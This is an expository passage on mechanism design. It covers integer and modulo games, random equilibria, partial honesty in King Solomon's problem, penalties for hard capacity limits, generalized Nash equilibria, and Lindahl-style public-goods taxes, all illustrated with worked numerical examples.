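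Other lies require different objections. If everyone reports 12 for Ann and 15 for Bob, Bob has to pay 12 for something he values at 6, so he needs a way to give it back. Repullo's mechanism covers every case by letting the dissenter name any outcome.

If people report only their own preferences, the designer cannot tell whether an objection like Ann's is justified or opportunistic. In the bad equilibrium of the second-price auction, Ann bids 0 and Bob bids 20. Suppose Ann responds by offering 5. Bob's bid contains no information about Ann, and she would make the same offer if Bob's value really were 20 and hers were 10, taking the object from the person who values it more. The designer could prevent this only by refusing every offer below 20, which would make the message useless to Ann. The designer therefore needs someone else to report Ann's preferences.

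It is enough for one other player to report each player's ranking. Maskin and Sjöström describe a 1988 mechanism by Saijo in which the players are arranged in a circle and each reports only their own ranking and one neighbour's. With five outcomes, there are 120 possible strict rankings. For ten players, this reduces the number of possible reports from about 6 × 10²⁰, if each player reports on the whole group, to 14,400. Richard McKelvey showed in 1989 that the reports could be smaller still. The designer needs a ranking only to check that the dissenter's request is no better for them than the agreed outcome a, so players can replace each ranking with the set of outcomes that the person ranks no higher than a. With five outcomes, there are only 16 such sets for a given a.

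### The integer game

When the players' reports conflict, whoever names the highest integer gets their favourite outcome. If Ann, Bob and Carol have different favourites and name 3, 8 and 5, Bob wins, but Ann or Carol could have won by naming 9. Whatever integers they name, any loser could have won by naming a higher one, so no profile of integers is an equilibrium.

This works only because there is no highest integer. With a limit of 100, all three could name 100, and the rule for ties would give one of them the prize. The other two could not name a higher number, so the disagreement would be stable. Without a limit, each integer does at least as well as the one below it whatever the others do, and sometimes better, so every choice is dominated by the next.

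Jackson's *Implementation in Undominated Strategies* (1992) calls such devices "tail-chasing" constructions. It shows that if the designer may use any mechanism and preferences satisfy a basic condition, every social choice rule can be implemented assuming only that players avoid dominated messages. Jackson attributes the strength of this result to the use of integers. In a mechanism by Thomas Palfrey and Sanjay Srivastava, for example, a player who lies about their own preferences can always improve the message by repeating the lie with a larger integer. Every lie is therefore dominated, though not necessarily by the truth.

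The integer game removes bad equilibria in much the same way. Players who disagree have nothing stable to do, as in the game of heads or tails, so the theory makes no prediction about their behaviour. A designer who relies on the integer game has to assume that people will avoid it because they could never settle down in it. A defender can reply that nobody enters it in the intended equilibrium, and that Maskin's theorem is about which goals are possible, not which rules to use. But if a goal is possible only because of the integer game, that possibility is in doubt. The objection does not affect the theorem's other half, that monotonicity is necessary, because the proof applies to any mechanism. Echenique and Núñez still cite Jackson's critique in 2026 as a reason to value tractable and realistic mechanisms.

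Jackson proposed that designers use only bounded mechanisms, in which any dominated message is dominated by an undominated one. Every finite mechanism is bounded.

### Finite contests and random messages

The modulo game is a finite substitute for the integer game. Each of n players names a number from 1 to n, and the remainder when the sum is divided by n determines who gets their favourite outcome. With two players, this is matching pennies. Given the others' numbers, any player can win by choosing the right one, so, as in the integer game, there is no equilibrium in which every player picks a number with certainty unless the players want the same outcome.

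Random choices bring the bad equilibria back. If everyone else picks a number at random, all remainders are equally likely whatever the last player does, so that player may as well pick at random too. Four players with different favourites can therefore be in equilibrium when each names their favourite and a random number. No single player can restore a consensus, and the result is a lottery over the four favourites, regardless of the designer's goal.

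An unlimited integer game does not fully solve this problem. Ann may want to start a contest but be unsure what the others will send. If they disagree, she can win by naming her favourite outcome and a high integer. If they agree on a false state, she is the lone dissenter, and the designer may refuse her request because she would gain from it in the state they report. Because of this risk, she may prefer a modest request that the designer would grant, so a bad equilibrium can remain.

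Maskin solves this by letting each message include a complete plan, which lists the permitted outcome the player would request for every combination of outcome and state the others might agree on. Ann can then prepare for both agreement and disagreement. With five outcomes and ten states, the plan has 50 entries. The mechanism also still needs unlimited integers.

Players can also find random messages attractive. In an example from Jackson, Ann always ranks a first and b second. Bob agrees with her in state 1 but ranks b first and a second in state 2. Outcomes c and d are worse for both. The designer wants a in state 1 and c in state 2. Ann chooses the row and Bob the column.

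| | Bob: 1 | Bob: 2 | Bob: 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann: 1 | c | d | d |
| Ann: 2 | d | a | b |
| Ann: 3 | d | b | a |

In state 2, the only equilibrium without randomisation is for both to send 1, which gives c as desired. Among messages 2 and 3, Ann always wants to match Bob, and Bob always wants to differ from her. But if each tosses a coin between 2 and 3, neither can do better by changing, and they get a or b, either of which they prefer to c. Jackson proved that every finite mechanism that implements this goal without randomisation has such an equilibrium.

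In this example, both players are indifferent between c and d in state 2, so no outcome is worse for them than the desired one. *Compellingness in Nash Implementation* (Chatterji, Kunimoto and Ramos, 2022) shows that a remedy is possible if the example is changed slightly so that both players strictly prefer c to d in state 2. The remedy keeps message 1 and replaces messages 2 and 3 with k messages arranged in a circle. The outcome is a if both players name the same point on the circle, b if Bob names the next point after Ann's, and d if they name any other two points. The outcome is c if both send message 1, and d if only one does.

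Suppose that in state 2 each player values their favourite at 1, their second choice at 0.8, c at 0.3 and d at 0. With two points on the circle, random play is worth 0.9 to each player, three times as much as c. With ten points, a and b each occur only a tenth of the time, so random play is worth (1 + 0.8)/10 = 0.18. The random equilibrium still exists, but both players now prefer the intended one.

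Chatterji and colleagues extend this idea to larger groups under a condition that requires, among other things, that the goal never select anyone's worst outcome. The designer needs no taxes or integer game, and needs to know only the players' rankings and a lower limit on how much they care about the difference between any two outcomes. An earlier version of the paper also shows that Jackson's problem can arise with three players who all matter to the outcome.

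This removes the players' motive for choosing a random equilibrium, which was Jackson's main worry. It does not achieve strong implementation if equilibria in random messages count, because bad equilibria remain. The designer must trust people to avoid an equilibrium that is worse for all of them, and the double auctions with little trade show that such equilibria are a real concern.

Bounded mechanisms can do more if players never use dominated messages. Jackson, Palfrey and Srivastava designed one in 1994 for two people dividing a supply of goods. In the intended equilibrium, each person reports both people's preferences. A person gets nothing if their report about the other contradicts the other's own report, so each wants the two to match. Reporting one's own preferences truthfully matters only if the other person instead sends a message that offers a choice between two bundles and leaves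 its sender with nothing. The designer then gives the first person whichever bundle their report ranks higher.

This mechanism implements any goal that depends only on rankings and always gives everyone something. But each person's only reason to report their own preferences honestly is the chance that the other person will send a message that makes no sense to send. Maskin and Sjöström call this the mechanism's most disturbing feature. This incentive also seems weak, since making the lie dominated in the same way raised honesty only slightly in the experiment by Brown and colleagues. Sjöström's 1994 mechanism avoids the problem for three or more people by having each report their own preferences and those of two neighbours.

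### How few numbers are enough?

When goods come in any amount, the number of possible messages is infinite, so economists measure a message space by its dimension, which is how many real numbers the players send in total. Hurwicz, Kenneth Mount and Stanley Reiter developed this approach in the early 1970s.

Simply counting the real numbers in a message would be a misleading measure of its size, because one real number can hold the digits of several. For example, alternating the digits of 0.1234 and 0.5678 gives 0.15263748, from which anyone can recover both. Theorists call this information smuggling and rule it out by requiring messages to affect outcomes smoothly.

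Reporting a whole valuation takes an enormous number of figures. Someone who consumes five goods, each in one of ten possible amounts, would have to state values for 100,000 bundles, and a function over all possible amounts has no finite list of values. An efficient allocation requires much less information. Let users share a link of capacity C, with user i receiving xᵢ and valuing it at vᵢ(xᵢ). Suppose there is a price λ ≥ 0 at which the users' demands add up to exactly C, and each user likes their own demand at least as well as any other amount at that price. For any other amounts yᵢ,

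vᵢ(xᵢ) − λxᵢ ≥ vᵢ(yᵢ) − λyᵢ.

Adding this up over the users gives

Σvᵢ(xᵢ) − Σvᵢ(yᵢ) ≥ λ(C − Σyᵢ).

If the amounts yᵢ fit within the capacity, the right-hand side cannot be negative, so no feasible allocation has a higher total value than the demanded amounts. One price and one demand per user are enough to establish this, so nobody has to describe the rest of their valuation. An efficient allocation normally has such a price if valuations are concave, meaning each extra unit is worth no more than the last. Without concavity, there may be no such price, and then the short message is not enough.

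Messages need to contain more than demands. If two users ask for 3 and 5 units of a link with capacity 8, the designer cannot tell whether moving a unit from one to the other would raise total value. Maskin and Sjöström report the same difficulty for exchange economies, where proposed trades usually contain too little information about how people would swap one good for another. Including prices in the messages provides the missing information, but users may then understate their demand to bring the price down. The tax rule therefore has to remove each user's influence over their own price.

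Stefan Reichelstein and Reiter calculated in 1988 how small the messages can be when every equilibrium must be a competitive market allocation. For n traders and L goods, the minimum dimension under their smoothness conditions is approximately

n(L − 1) + L/(n − 1).

The first term is for the amounts the traders propose for themselves, and the second is for prices. Ten traders and five goods need about 41 numbers, or roughly four per person. For K public goods, which everyone shares, a 1981 mechanism by Mark Walker uses one number per person for each good. Its total of nK numbers for n people is the minimum for any smooth mechanism with efficient equilibria. The drawback of these small mechanisms is that they can require more resources than are available when the players are out of equilibrium.

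### A slight preference for honesty

All these constructions assume that players don't care whether their messages are true. A partially honest player cares about outcomes first, but prefers a true message to a false one when both lead to equally good outcomes. Dutta and Sen proved in 2012 that if there are at least three players and at least one is partially honest, the no-veto-power condition is sufficient for implementation in Nash equilibrium, even if the goal is not monotonic. Savva (2018), in *Strong implementation with partially honest individuals*, reviews this result and extends the approach to players who form coalitions, which is what "strong" refers to in that title.

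Repullo's mechanism shows why a little honesty is enough. If everyone agrees on a false state, a partially honest player prefers to report the true state while still naming the agreed outcome, because this leaves the outcome unchanged. That player is then a lone dissenter, and the integer game and no veto power already rule out bad equilibria with a lone dissenter. The honest player can therefore act as the whistle-blower without any change in the ranking of outcomes.

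That argument still relies on the integer game. Kartik, Tercieux and Holden (2013), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, avoid it with a mechanism for two players. Applied to King Solomon's problem, it asks both women who the mother is. The child goes to whomever Anna names, and Anna pays a fine if Bess names someone else. Let the child be worth 10 to its mother and 6 to the impostor, with a fine of 30, and let Bess get an extra 0.1 from telling the truth. If Bess is the mother, the payoffs to Anna and Bess are:

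| | Bess names Bess | Bess names Anna |
|---|---|---|
| Anna names Bess | 0, 10.1 | −30, 10 |
| Anna names Anna | −24, 0.1 | 6, 0 |

Bess's answer does not affect who gets the child, so telling the truth leaves her 0.1 better off whatever Anna says. Anna expects this and names Bess to avoid the fine. If Anna is the mother, Bess again does best to tell the truth, and Anna keeps her child. Nobody pays a fine in either case, and Anna only has to assume that Bess will not choose an answer that is always worse for her. Since the argument uses strict dominance, it also rules out equilibria in which the players randomize.

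Kartik and colleagues prove that this method works for any social choice function if the designer can punish one player enough without affecting the honest one. The designer can do this with money when the first player's valuations are bounded, or by taking away one person's goods in an exchange economy. The social choice function may even depend on facts that don't change anyone's preferences over outcomes, which no ordinary mechanism could detect.

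A preference for honesty does not by itself rule out random equilibria, so the mechanism has to be designed carefully. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in an earlier version of the paper, consider three partially honest players who each report one of three states. Any two matching reports decide the outcome, and all three players pay a large fine if no reports match. Telling the truth is then the only equilibrium without randomisation. But if the true state is 1 and all three players are indifferent between the outcomes for states 2 and 3, there is also an equilibrium in which one player reports 2 and the others choose randomly between 2 and 3. Every player prefers honesty, but anyone who switches to the truth risks leaving three different reports and triggering the fines.

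In Solomon's case, the result depends on the extra 0.1. If Anna is the mother but expects Bess to name herself, Anna will give up the child to avoid the fine. Bess would therefore benefit from convincing Anna that she will lie, and only Bess's slight preference for honesty keeps this threat from being credible. If Bess held a grudge against Anna worth more than 0.1, the threat would be credible, because Bess would then want Anna to pay the fine.

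Savva cites experimental evidence from Sjaak Hurkens and Navin Kartik that people either are always honest or tend to lie only when they gain from it, which fits the definition of partial honesty. In the experiment by Brown and colleagues, beginners gained nothing from lying, yet they were honest only 65% of the time even when they had to put the claim in words. But their lies benefited the other worker, which gave them a motive that Bess lacks. If Bess were honest at that rate, Anna would still do best to tell the truth, but her average fine would be 10.5, more than the child is worth to its mother.

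## How large must a penalty be to make a constraint hard?

The fine in Solomon's problem stops Anna from claiming a child who is not hers. Fines can also stop people from using more of a resource than there is. A hard constraint is a limit that nobody may exceed, even at a cost. *Mechanism design for resource allocation in networks with intergroup competition* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2013) gives the capacity of a network link as an example, because users cannot break it "at any cost (in the short run)". A tax does not physically prevent anyone from exceeding a limit, so it makes the constraint hard only if the players respect the limit in every equilibrium.

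Suppose two users share a link with a capacity of 6 units. User 1 values x units at 12x − x², and user 2 values them at 8x − x². A little more capacity is worth 12 − 2x per unit to user 1 and 8 − 2x per unit to user 2. If nothing stopped them, they would take 6 and 4 units, or 10 in total. The best split within the limit is 4 units for user 1 and 2 for user 2, with a total value of 32 + 12 = 44. At this split, both users value slightly more capacity at 4 per unit. This is the shadow price of the limit, the rate at which total value would rise if the capacity grew. If user 1 gets a units and user 2 gets the other 6 − a, total value is 44 − 2(a − 4)².

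Two users each choose how much to use, and both pay a penalty if their total use exceeds 6. The penalty can depend in several ways on the excess E, which is total use minus 6.

| Penalty | Each user pays, if E is positive |
|---|---|
| Flat | F |
| Linear | rE |
| Quadratic | kE² |
| Infinite | More than any finite sum |

### A fixed rate per unit of excess

With a linear penalty, a user who cuts back while the total is above 6 saves r per unit. Each user therefore cuts back until their marginal value of capacity equals r. User 1 takes 6 − r/2 and user 2 takes 4 − r/2, for a total of 10 − r. This total exceeds the limit of 6 whenever r is below 4.

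From r = 4 upwards, total use is exactly 6 in every equilibrium and nobody pays a fine. A split is an equilibrium if neither user wants to go over the limit at a cost of r per unit, and neither has more than they want. For user 1's amount a, this means that

12 − 2a ≤ r, 2a − 4 ≤ r and 2 ≤ a ≤ 6.

| r | User 1 | User 2 | Total use | Lowest total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 4 | 10 | Over the limit |
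| 2 | 5 | 3 | 8 | Over the limit |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 44 |
| 6 | 3 to 5 | 1 to 3 | 6 | 42 |
| 8 or more | 2 to 6 | 0 to 4 | 6 | 36 |

At r = 4, the best split is the only equilibrium. A harsher penalty still secures the limit, but it also makes inefficient splits stable because the penalty has a kink at the limit, where going over costs r per unit but cutting back saves nothing. If r is 8 and user 1 has taken all 6 units, user 2 would value a first unit at almost 8 but would pay 8 in fines for it. User 1 has no reason to make room, so whichever user claims the capacity first can keep it.

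At r = 3.6, which is slightly too low, the users exceed the limit by 0.4 units. They respect it when the rate is slightly too high, at r = 4.4, and even the worst equilibrium then has a total value of 43.92. A designer who knows the shadow price only approximately should therefore set the rate slightly above their estimate of it.

But the designer may not know the shadow price even approximately, and it can change. Suppose that on busy days the users' values rise to 16x − x² and 12x − x². The best split is still 4 and 2, but the shadow price is now 8. A rate of 4, which is exactly right on quiet days, lets total use reach 10 on busy days. A rate of 8 enforces the limit on both kinds of day, but on quiet days any split of the limit that gives user 1 between 2 and 6 units is an equilibrium. This rate therefore strongly implements the limit but only weakly implements the best split. To strongly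 implement both, the designer has to learn the shadow price from the users' messages, as in *A General Mechanism Design Methodology for Social Utility Maximization with Linear Constraints* (Sinha and Anastasopoulos, 2018).

Each user pays the full rate r for every unit of excess. If the two users instead split a single fine equally, it would have to be 8 per unit on a quiet day, because a user who cut back by one unit would save only half the fine. With a hundred users, the shared fine would have to be a hundred times the shadow price.

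Harsh fines don't cause this damage when each user has a personal limit. If the designer knew the best split, she could set quotas of 4 and 2 and fine each user only for exceeding their own quota. Any rate of 4 or more would then make the best split the only equilibrium. But a high enough fine would make quotas of 3 and 3 just as stable, with a total value of 42.

### When nobody can comply alone

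A flat fine is the same however far users exceed the limit, so a user who exceeds it will take their favourite amount, which is 6 for user 1 and 4 for user 2. Starting from a split of a and 6 − a, user 1 would gain (6 − a)² before the fine, and user 2 would gain (a − 2)². A fine of 4 is just enough to deter both users at the best split, a = 4. At any other split, one of them would gain more than the fine.

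The flat fine of 4 still fails, because both users taking their favourite amounts is also an equilibrium. To bring the total down from 10 to 6, user 1 would have to cut back from 6 to 2, or user 2 from 4 to 0. Either user would lose 16 in value by doing so and save only the fine of 4. A fine above 16 removes this equilibrium, but it makes every split that gives user 1 between 2 and 6 units an equilibrium, so no flat fine guarantees both the limit and the best split.

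With three users, a flat fine may not even enforce the limit. Suppose each values x units at 12x − x² and uses 6. Any two of them use 12 units together, so the third cannot bring the total within the limit by cutting back and will pay the fine either way. Since 6 is also the amount each user likes best, no one gains by changing their use, and this is an equilibrium however large the fine is. A linear penalty works at a rate of 8, the shadow price with three such users, because each user saves money by cutting back even if the others do not.

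An infinite penalty on everyone fails with only two users. If both request 7 units, neither user alone can bring the total down to 6, even by requesting nothing. Each faces an infinite penalty whatever they request, which makes any difference in their own units irrelevant. Neither can gain by changing their request, so the violation is an equilibrium. A large finite fine would not have this effect, because user 1 would still rather pay it and have 6 units than pay it and have 7.

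A request for 7 units from a link that carries 6 can never succeed, so it is dominated, and the designer could refuse it. With two users, refusing requests above 6 solves the problem, because either user can then restore compliance by withdrawing. This fails with the three users above, because if all three request 6, nobody can restore compliance alone. Unlike a request for 7, a request for 6 is not dominated, because it is the best choice if the others request nothing. The designer could limit each of the three to 3 units, so that any one of them could always restore compliance, but then nobody could use more than half of the link, even when the others did not need it.

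A link that fails for everyone when overloaded creates a similar problem without any fine. If two users each request 6 units and the link fails, both get nothing, and a user who withdrew would still get nothing.

### Penalties that start gently

Under a quadratic penalty, the charge for a little more excess is 2kE per unit, and it is the same for both users. User 1 takes 6 − kE and user 2 takes 4 − kE. Since their total is 6 + E,

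E = 4/(1 + 2k).

The excess is 1.33 for k = 1, 0.19 for k = 10 and 0.02 for k = 100. It is never zero because a squared penalty has a slope of zero at the limit (Reulke, Touati and El-Azouzi, 2026, *Equilibrium and Infeasibility*). The first small violation adds almost no penalty, so any user who values more capacity will go slightly over.

The advantage is that each k has only one equilibrium. Both users face the same marginal charge, so user 1 always has 2 units more than user 2, and the amounts approach 4 and 2 as k grows. Uniqueness depends on each unit being worth less to a user than the last. Ba and Pang (2018), in *Exact Penalization of Generalized Nash Equilibrium Problems*, give an example in which every unit is worth the same, and the squared penalty leaves a line of equilibria, all slightly over the limit.

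With a safety margin, the quadratic penalty can secure the limit. Suppose the designer knows only that the shadow price is never above 8. She sets k = 40 and starts charging at a total of 5.9 units instead of 6. At a total of 6, the marginal charge is 2 × 40 × 0.1 = 8 per unit, enough to stop the users there on a busy day. On a quiet day they stop at about 5.95. The only equilibrium then gives them about 3.98 and 1.98 units, with a total value of 43.8, whereas a linear penalty of 8 could leave them with as little as 36. However, a little capacity stays idle on quiet days, and the users pay a small tax even though they respect the limit.

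The form of a gentle penalty also determines which split it selects. Reulke and colleagues compare their method with John Nash's bargaining game, in which two players each demand an amount and get nothing if the demands are incompatible. Every exact division is an equilibrium of this game, but when Nash made the boundary between compatible and incompatible demands gradual, only the division that maximizes the product of the players' gains remained an equilibrium in the limit. By the same reasoning, if the risk that the link fails for everyone rises steeply around 6 units, the users settle near 3.3 and 2.7 instead of 4 and 2. User 1 has more to lose from a failure and so gives up more capacity to avoid one.

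### Equilibria under a limit that nobody can break

Theorists often leave out the penalty and assume that players can only choose what the others' choices leave available. A generalized Nash equilibrium is a profile of choices within the shared limit from which no player can gain by a change that also stays within it. In the example, x is such an equilibrium if x₁ + x₂ ≤ 6 and, for each user i,

vᵢ(xᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(yᵢ) for every yᵢ that fits within the capacity the other user leaves.

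These equilibria are all the splits that give user 1 between 2 and 6 units, the same as under a linear penalty of 8 or more. According to *On local uniqueness of normalized Nash equilibria* (2022), games with shared constraints usually have several equilibria, even when they are otherwise well behaved.

At each split, user i has a personal shadow price λᵢ, the value to that user of a little more capacity. When user 1 has a units, λ₁ = 12 − 2a and λ₂ = 2a − 4. *The Efficiency of Generalized Nash and Variational Equilibria* (Kulkarni, 2019) interprets these as prices that an administrator could charge for capacity. A split at which they are equal is called a variational equilibrium. In the example, this happens only when user 1 has 4 units and user 2 has 2, where both prices are 4.

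Kulkarni shows that if users care only about their own share, every variational equilibrium is efficient, but other generalized equilibria can be arbitrarily inefficient. For example, suppose one user values each unit at 1 and another at 0.01. Any split that uses the whole capacity is a generalized equilibrium, including giving everything to the second user, which achieves only 1% of the possible value.

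Equal prices do not guarantee the highest total value if users also benefit from each other's use. In a two-user version of an example by Kulkarni, each unit is worth 0.01 to user 1 and 0.02 to user 2, but user 2 also gains 1 from every unit that user 1 has. At equal prices user 2 takes all the capacity, which creates a total of 0.02 per unit, while giving it to user 1 would create 1.01.

If users pay for everything they use, an administrator who cannot tell them apart has to charge them all the same price, which is a convincing reason to expect the variational equilibrium. This reasoning doesn't apply to a fine for exceeding the limit, because the same fine for everyone can support different personal prices. When r = 8 and user 1 has all 6 units, λ₁ is 0 and λ₂ is 8, although both users face the same rule. Ba and Pang also doubt that variational equilibria always deserve special attention.

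Rosen (1965), in *Existence and Uniqueness of Equilibrium Points for Concave N-Person Games*, studied games with shared constraints and introduced a broader way to choose among the equilibria. In a normalized equilibrium, the personal prices are in fixed proportions:

λᵢ = βᵢλ₀,

where λ₀ is a common price and the weights βᵢ are positive. For given weights, the normalized equilibrium is unique if the payoffs meet a strict form of concavity. Equal weights give 4 and 2 in the example. If user 1's weight is three times user 2's, the result is 3 and 3, with prices of 6 and 2. As *Nash and Wardrop equilibria in aggregative games with coupling constraints* (2017) explains, the weights determine how the players share the burden of the constraint.

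A designer can turn these prices into fines. If user 1 pays 6 per unit of excess and user 2 pays 2, the only equilibrium gives each user 3. More generally, if neither rate exceeds 8, the users respect the limit when their rates add up to at least 8. When the rates add up to exactly 8, only one split is an equilibrium.

Boucekkine, Krawczyk and Vallée (2008), in *Towards an understanding of tradeoffs between regional wealth*, apply this idea to Flanders and Wallonia, two Belgian regions that share a national limit on emissions. Around 2000, Wallonia produced 24% of Belgium's output with 33% of its energy, and Flanders produced 57% with 61%, so the regions were likely to disagree over how to divide the burden. In the model, the regulator chooses the weights, computes the equilibrium and uses its shadow prices as fines. They point out that this works only if the chosen weights give exactly one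 equilibrium.

Fines can produce other equilibria even when the normalized equilibrium is unique for given weights. The two-user game has a unique normalized equilibrium for any positive weights, but many splits are equilibria under a common rate of 6. The regulator must set the fines exactly equal to the prices, and she must know how much each region earns from its energy to calculate them.

### A threshold for other games

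A designer who knows how quickly players can gain by breaking a limit, and how quickly the penalty grows, can enforce the limit without knowing the exact shadow price. For one decision-maker, Ba and Pang prove that if value changes by at most α per unit of movement, and the penalty function rises by at least γ per unit of distance from the permitted region, then any weight ρ above α/γ makes complying optimal. This is because a violation of size d gains at most αd and incurs a penalty of at least ργd.

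Reulke and colleagues obtain a similar threshold for games. Let player i's utility be uᵢ − ρψᵢ, where ψᵢ is zero when player i complies and positive otherwise. Consider a generalized equilibrium at which no change by a single player alters that player's utility by more than αᵤ per unit, and any change that affects the player's penalty function alters it by at least αψ per unit. The same choices are then an equilibrium of the penalised game whenever

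ρ > αᵤ/αψ.

In the two-user example, capacity is never worth more than 12 per unit, and each extra unit of use adds one unit of excess. A penalty rate above 12 is therefore sufficient, but it is not necessary, since a rate of 8 preserves every generalized equilibrium and a rate of 4 preserves the best split.

This result shows that good equilibria survive the penalty, which is what weak implementation needs. Strong implementation also requires that the penalised game have no equilibrium outside the limit, and a linear penalty does not always ensure this. In an example by Ba and Pang, two players each choose an amount between 0 and 4 and value every unit at 1. There are three limits:

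x₁ + x₂ ≤ 2, 2x₁ − x₂ ≤ 2 and 2x₂ − x₁ ≤ 2.

Each player pays ρ times the sum of the excesses. If both choose 2, they exceed the first limit by 2 and meet the other two exactly. If player 1 cuts back slightly, the first excess shrinks, but the excess over the third limit grows by the same amount. The fine stays the same, so player 1 only loses by cutting back. The same is true of player 2 and the second limit. Both choosing 2 is therefore an equilibrium, despite the violation, however large ρ is.

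The solution is to make the players pay ρ times the square root of the sum of the squared excesses instead. A small new excess then adds little to the fine when there is already a large one, and cutting back reduces the fine. If ρ is above 1, no equilibrium breaks any of the limits. Ba and Pang's general condition is that at every profile outside the limits, at least one player can reduce the penalty function at some minimum rate α′ by changing only their own choice. A penalty weight above α/α′ then rules out every equilibrium outside the limits. The linear penalty in the two-user example meets this condition because whoever is using capacity can always reduce the excess one for one. A flat fine fails the condition because a small cut in use usually leaves the fine unchanged.

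Mathematicians call a penalty exact if the penalised game has the same equilibria as the constrained game at every sufficiently large finite weight. Exactness helps them compute equilibria, but it may not help a designer who wants only one. Ba and Pang work through a game almost identical to the two-user example, in which the players prefer amounts of 1 and ½ but the total may not exceed 1. With a linear penalty of 1 or more, the first player can get any amount from ½ to 1, as in the constrained game. A penalty of exactly ½ would leave only the variational equilibrium, in which the players get ¾ and ¼.

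No penalty weight is large enough if a player cannot comply. Reulke and colleagues illustrate this with two players who divide a dollar. Each must get a minimum amount and wants to leave part of the dollar unused, but player 1 wants to leave less than player 2. At any division that satisfies both, player 1 can take a little more without breaking their own constraint. In one case, increasing penalties lead to demands of 0.6 and 0.3. Player 2's constraint remains broken because player 1 has taken too much for player 2 to meet it.

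### Fines that people cannot pay or can escape

So far, the designer could collect any fine. Suppose instead that each user can pay at most W, because they have no more money or the law limits their liability. At any split within the limit, at least one user could gain 4 or more by taking their favourite amount, so if W is below 4, no fine of any form can enforce the limit.

More wealth makes the best split stable before it removes the bad equilibrium. Let r = 4, and suppose that both users take their favourite amounts, for an excess of 4. The full fine would be 16 each, but each user can pay only W. Each user's best alternative is to cut back by 2 units, which loses 4 in value and still leaves a fine of 8. A user who can pay less than 12 prefers not to cut back. For W between 4 and 12, both the best split and the full violation are therefore equilibria.

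Raising the rate makes this worse. At r = 8 or more, a user who cuts back only slightly still owes the maximum, so the only useful response is to remove the whole excess, at a cost of 16. The designer then needs W above 16 to rule out the violation, which is more than user 2's entire benefit of 12 from the link at the best split.

The stated fine must also be higher if the designer doesn't detect every excess. If the designer notices an excess with probability p, whatever its size, the expected fine is p times the stated one. Users care only about the expected fine because their utility is quasi-linear. To have the same effect as a fine of 4 per unit that is always imposed, the rate must be 4/p, or 40 if the designer notices one excess in ten. But no user can pay more than W, so the expected fine cannot exceed pW. With p = 0.1, the best split is stable only if each user can pay at least 40,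 and it is the only equilibrium only if each can pay more than 120. Once the fine reaches the most that users can pay, the designer can strengthen enforcement only by inspecting more often or finding another sanction.

The designer could disconnect violators. At the best split, user 1 would lose a value of 32 by losing access, however little money user 1 has. But the designer would have to measure each user's consumption and set a standard for who took too much, whereas a collective fine requires only a meter for the whole link. Meters can also report an excess that did not occur. With a linear penalty, a false excess of 0.1 units costs each user 0.1r. With an infinite penalty, users would do better to stay off the link if there were even a tiny chance of a false reading.

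## How can prices and taxes make every equilibrium efficient?

A designer who does not know the shadow price can learn it from the users by charging each one a price that depends only on the others' reports. Economists developed this method for public goods before engineers applied it to network capacity.

### A park with three prices

Suppose three residents plan a park that costs 6 per hectare. Once the park has y hectares, a little more land is worth 5 − y, 4 − y and 3 − y per hectare to them. They all use the same park, so the best size is the one at which these values add up to the cost:

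(5 − y) + (4 − y) + (3 − y) = 6, which gives y = 2.

On their own, the residents would buy no land, because none of them values even the first hectare at its cost of 6. At the best size, 2 hectares, they value additional land at 3, 2 and 1 per hectare. If the designer charged them these amounts as personal prices, each would ask for 2 hectares, and the payments would cover the cost. Economists call this a Lindahl equilibrium.

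Theodore Groves and John Ledyard published the first mechanism with efficient equilibria for public goods in 1977. Each resident i sends a number mᵢ, which may be negative, and the size y of the park is the sum of the numbers. With n residents and a cost of κ per unit, resident i pays

tᵢ = κy/n + (γ/2)[((n − 1)/n)(mᵢ − m̄₋ᵢ)² − σ²₋ᵢ],

where m̄₋ᵢ and σ²₋ᵢ are the average and the variance of the others' numbers, and γ is a positive constant. Residents who want a larger park than the others do have to send a number above the average. Each further increase then costs them γ(mᵢ − y/n) per unit on top of their share of the cost. These extra amounts add up to zero, so in every equilibrium the residents' marginal values add up to κ, and the park has the best size. Ledyard and Groves (1980), in *The Existence of Efficient and Incentive Compatible Equilibria with Public Goods*, proved that such equilibria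 exist, so the result is not an empty one.

The mechanism can leave someone worse off than having no park. With γ = 1, the three residents send 5/3, 2/3 and −1/3, and the third pays 4.5 for a park that they value at 4. Hurwicz avoided this problem in *Outcome Functions Yielding Walrasian and Lindahl Allocations at Nash Equilibrium Points* (1979) by implementing the Lindahl equilibrium itself. Walker (1981), in *A Simple Incentive Compatible Scheme for Attaining Lindahl Allocations*, did the same with only one number per person. Walker's residents form a circle, so that resident 1 follows resident n, and the tax is

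tᵢ = (κ/n + mᵢ₊₂ − mᵢ₊₁)y.

The bracket is resident i's personal price, which depends only on the numbers of the next two people. By changing mᵢ, resident i can choose any size of park at that price, so they pick the size at which a little more land is worth exactly the price. The differences between the numbers cancel out around the circle, so the prices add up to κ. In the example, the only equilibrium numbers are 1, 0 and 1. They give prices of 3, 2 and 1 and taxes of 6, 4 and 2, which cover the cost of 12. *The Walker-Groves-Ledyard Mechanism* points out that nobody can lose, because any resident could bring the size down to zero and pay nothing.

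Healy and Mathevet (2012), in *Designing stable mechanisms for economic environments*, found necessary and sufficient conditions for implementing Lindahl and competitive market allocations. If each person sends a single number, it must amount to a purchase at a price that the others' messages determine. Any smooth mechanism with single-number messages therefore has to work in much the same way as Walker's rule.

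### One tax with three parts

Sinha and Anastasopoulos extend the method to hard constraints. On a link with capacity C, each user i sends a demand yᵢ and a price pᵢ, which is a proposal for what the others should pay per unit. If the demands fit within the capacity, each user receives xᵢ = yᵢ, and if not, the designer scales them down until they fit. With p̄₋ᵢ for the average price that the other users quote, user i pays

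tᵢ = p̄₋ᵢxᵢ + (pᵢ − p̄₋ᵢ)² + η pᵢ p̄₋ᵢ(C − Σxⱼ)²,

where η is a positive constant. The first part is the payment for capacity, at a price that user i cannot influence. The second is a mismatch charge for quoting a different price from the others. The third is an idle-capacity charge, which applies when users quote positive prices although some of the link is unused.

On a network, users quote a price for each link on their route and pay the sum of the taxes for those links. A user whose data crosses three links sends four numbers, however complicated their valuation is. *Distributed Mechanism Design with Learning Guarantees* (2017) presents related mechanisms in which each person's allocation and tax depend only on their neighbours' messages.

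The tax comes from the conditions that identify the best allocation. Mathematicians call them the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker, or KKT, conditions. For a single link, they require a price λ, the shadow price, with four properties:

| Condition | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Primal feasibility | Σxᵢ ≤ C | The allocation fits the link |
| Dual feasibility | λ ≥ 0 | The price is not negative |
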